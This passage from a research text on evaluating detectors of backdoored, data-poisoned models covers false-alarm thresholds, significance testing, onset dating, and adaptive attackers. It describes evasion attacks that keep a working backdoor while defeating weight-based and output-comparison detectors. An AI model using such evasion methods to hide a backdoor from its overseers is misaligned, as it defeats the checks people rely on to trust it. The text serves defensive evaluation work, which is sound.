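A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts ASR from 90 percent to zero but also cuts clean accuracy from 70 to 3 percent scores (0.90 − 0.67 + 1) / 2, or about 0.62. The second defence scores higher even though it ruins the model.

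### How many clean runs are enough?

Checking a run many times increases the risk of a false alarm. If each look has a false positive rate of 1 percent and the looks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 looks is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18

Neighbouring checkpoints are similar, so the real figure should be lower. If all 20 looks always agreed, it would be 1 percent. The laboratory can take the highest of the 20 scores from each clean run and set the threshold using those maxima, without having to guess where the real figure lies between these values. Khilar does something similar for a score that takes the maximum over several layers, recomputing that maximum for every pair of clean models.

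Setting the threshold takes enough clean runs to keep false alarms rare. A common choice is the highest score among n clean runs set aside for this. A new clean run of the same kind then has a 1 in n + 1 chance of exceeding the threshold, because any of the n + 1 runs is equally likely to have the highest score. For one of the model families Khilar tested, the threshold came from a single clean model, so the next clean model would have a 50 percent chance of a false alarm. Lowering that chance to 1 percent takes 99 clean runs.

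Checking the false positive rate requires a further set of clean runs. If the true rate is r, the chance of no false alarms in six runs is (1 − r)⁶, which is 5 percent when r is 39 percent. Six runs with no false alarms are therefore compatible with any rate up to 39 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Lowering that upper bound to 1 percent takes about 300 runs with no false alarms. A single false alarm among the 300 raises the bound to about 1.6 percent.

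Pooling different kinds of clean run can hide a high false-alarm rate in one kind. If 30 of the 300 runs use a low learning rate and none of them causes an alarm, the upper bound on the false-alarm rate for that group is still about 10 percent. A laboratory that expects false alarms from one kind of clean run should train more runs of that kind.

### When is an improvement real?

Suppose the test includes 100 poisoned runs that acquired a working backdoor. The final-checkpoint detector catches 70 and the combined detector catches 80, with both thresholds set to give the same false positive rate. How convincing that 10-run difference is depends on how often the two detectors disagree.

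| Runs only the combined detector catches | Runs only the final-checkpoint detector catches | Total change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 70 to 80 | about 0.03 |
| 30 | 20 | 70 to 80 | about 0.20 |

These values come from an exact McNemar test, which considers only the runs on which the detectors disagree. If the detectors were equally good, each disagreement would be like a fair coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 14 to 4, in either direction, would then occur about 3 percent of the time, and one at least as uneven as 30 to 20 about 20 percent of the time. Readers can't distinguish these cases if a paper reports only the totals of 70 and 80.

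The unit in this test is the training run. Twenty checkpoints from each of 100 runs give 2,000 models but only 100 independent samples. All the checkpoints from a run and its clean twin must go into the same set, either tuning or test. Otherwise the detector could recognise the particular run instead of its backdoor.

Researchers should also choose the trajectory statistic before they see the test results. If they try five useless and independent statistics, the chance that at least one reaches p = 0.03 is about 14 percent.

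### Detection, delay and dating

A developmental detector can decide at the end of a run whether the model has a backdoor, raise an alarm during training, and estimate when the backdoor appeared. Each of these tasks needs its own score.

Suppose a backdoor appears at step 400. The detector raises an alarm at step 900 and, using everything recorded up to then, estimates that the backdoor appeared at step 450. Its delay is 500 steps, but its dating error is only 50. A detector with a long delay can't save much training time, but it may still help an investigator find the responsible data.

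The measure of detection delay has to account for backdoors that a detector misses. Suppose detector A catches nine of ten backdoors, each 500 steps after onset, while detector B catches only three, each 100 steps after onset. Averaging only the successes makes B look five times as fast. Counting each miss as an infinite delay gives A a median delay of 500 steps and B an infinite median.

An alarm before the onset can also be correct, because the one-step check from Seddik and colleagues can detect undeclared poison as soon as it enters training, before the model has learned the backdoor. The laboratory should therefore record both the first poisoned step and the onset. An alarm between the two counts as an early detection, and an alarm before the first poisoned step counts as a false alarm.

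Accuracy may also depend on the stage of training, which a single average over all stages would hide. Jia and colleagues told malicious training providers from honest ones with 99.6 percent accuracy when they repeated training from epoch 100, but only 74.0 percent when they started from random weights. Early in a run, honest copies differ more because of random choices in training, so a malicious copy stands out less.

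Errors in dating a backdoor are meaningful only if the laboratory defines the onset carefully. In one of Hu and colleagues' experiments with poisoned pretraining data, ASR over 32 attempts rose from 0.2 percent after pretraining to 22.5 percent after supervised fine-tuning, so an ASR curve would put the onset in the wrong stage. For pretrained models, a laboratory could give a copy of each checkpoint the same short fine-tuning on clean data before measuring ASR. This would help separate when the model learned the backdoor from when it became able to express it.

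A dating method should also beat a constant guess, such as the median onset in the tuning runs. The spacing of the checkpoints limits how precise any method can be. If they are 50 steps apart, an onset between two of them is uncertain by up to 50 steps.

### Attackers who know the detector

The last set of runs should come from people who know exactly how each detector works and try to evade it. They need the same amount of time and computing for each of the four scores. Otherwise, a new trajectory detector might seem more robust than an old static one only because nobody has tried to evade it.

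The results should include the ASR and clean accuracy of the evading models along with the detection rate, because a model that passes inspection because its backdoor no longer works should not count as a successful evasion. One of Khilar's attacks on the weight-reading method kept an ASR of 100 percent and normal clean accuracy while reducing the number of triggers recovered from two out of two to zero. Another attack also evaded the method, but one version of it destroyed the backdoor in four of eight models.

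An attack that defeats one kind of detector may have no effect on another. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested Diff Mining, an existing method that compares the output probabilities of two models. Diff Mining ranked a whale-related word first among 72,558 words for an ordinary backdoored model, but 8,582nd for a version trained to evade such comparisons. The best weight-based method in the same tests ranked such a word first for both models. A different evasion worked against the weight-based methods but not against those based on activations or outputs, and no single method withstood both evasions.

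A combined score might therefore be harder to evade than either of its parts, but the laboratory has to test it against attackers who target the combination. Adding the models these attackers produce to the tuning set, as *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* did with 50 such models, may improve a detector. The attackers then need a chance to evade the updated version.
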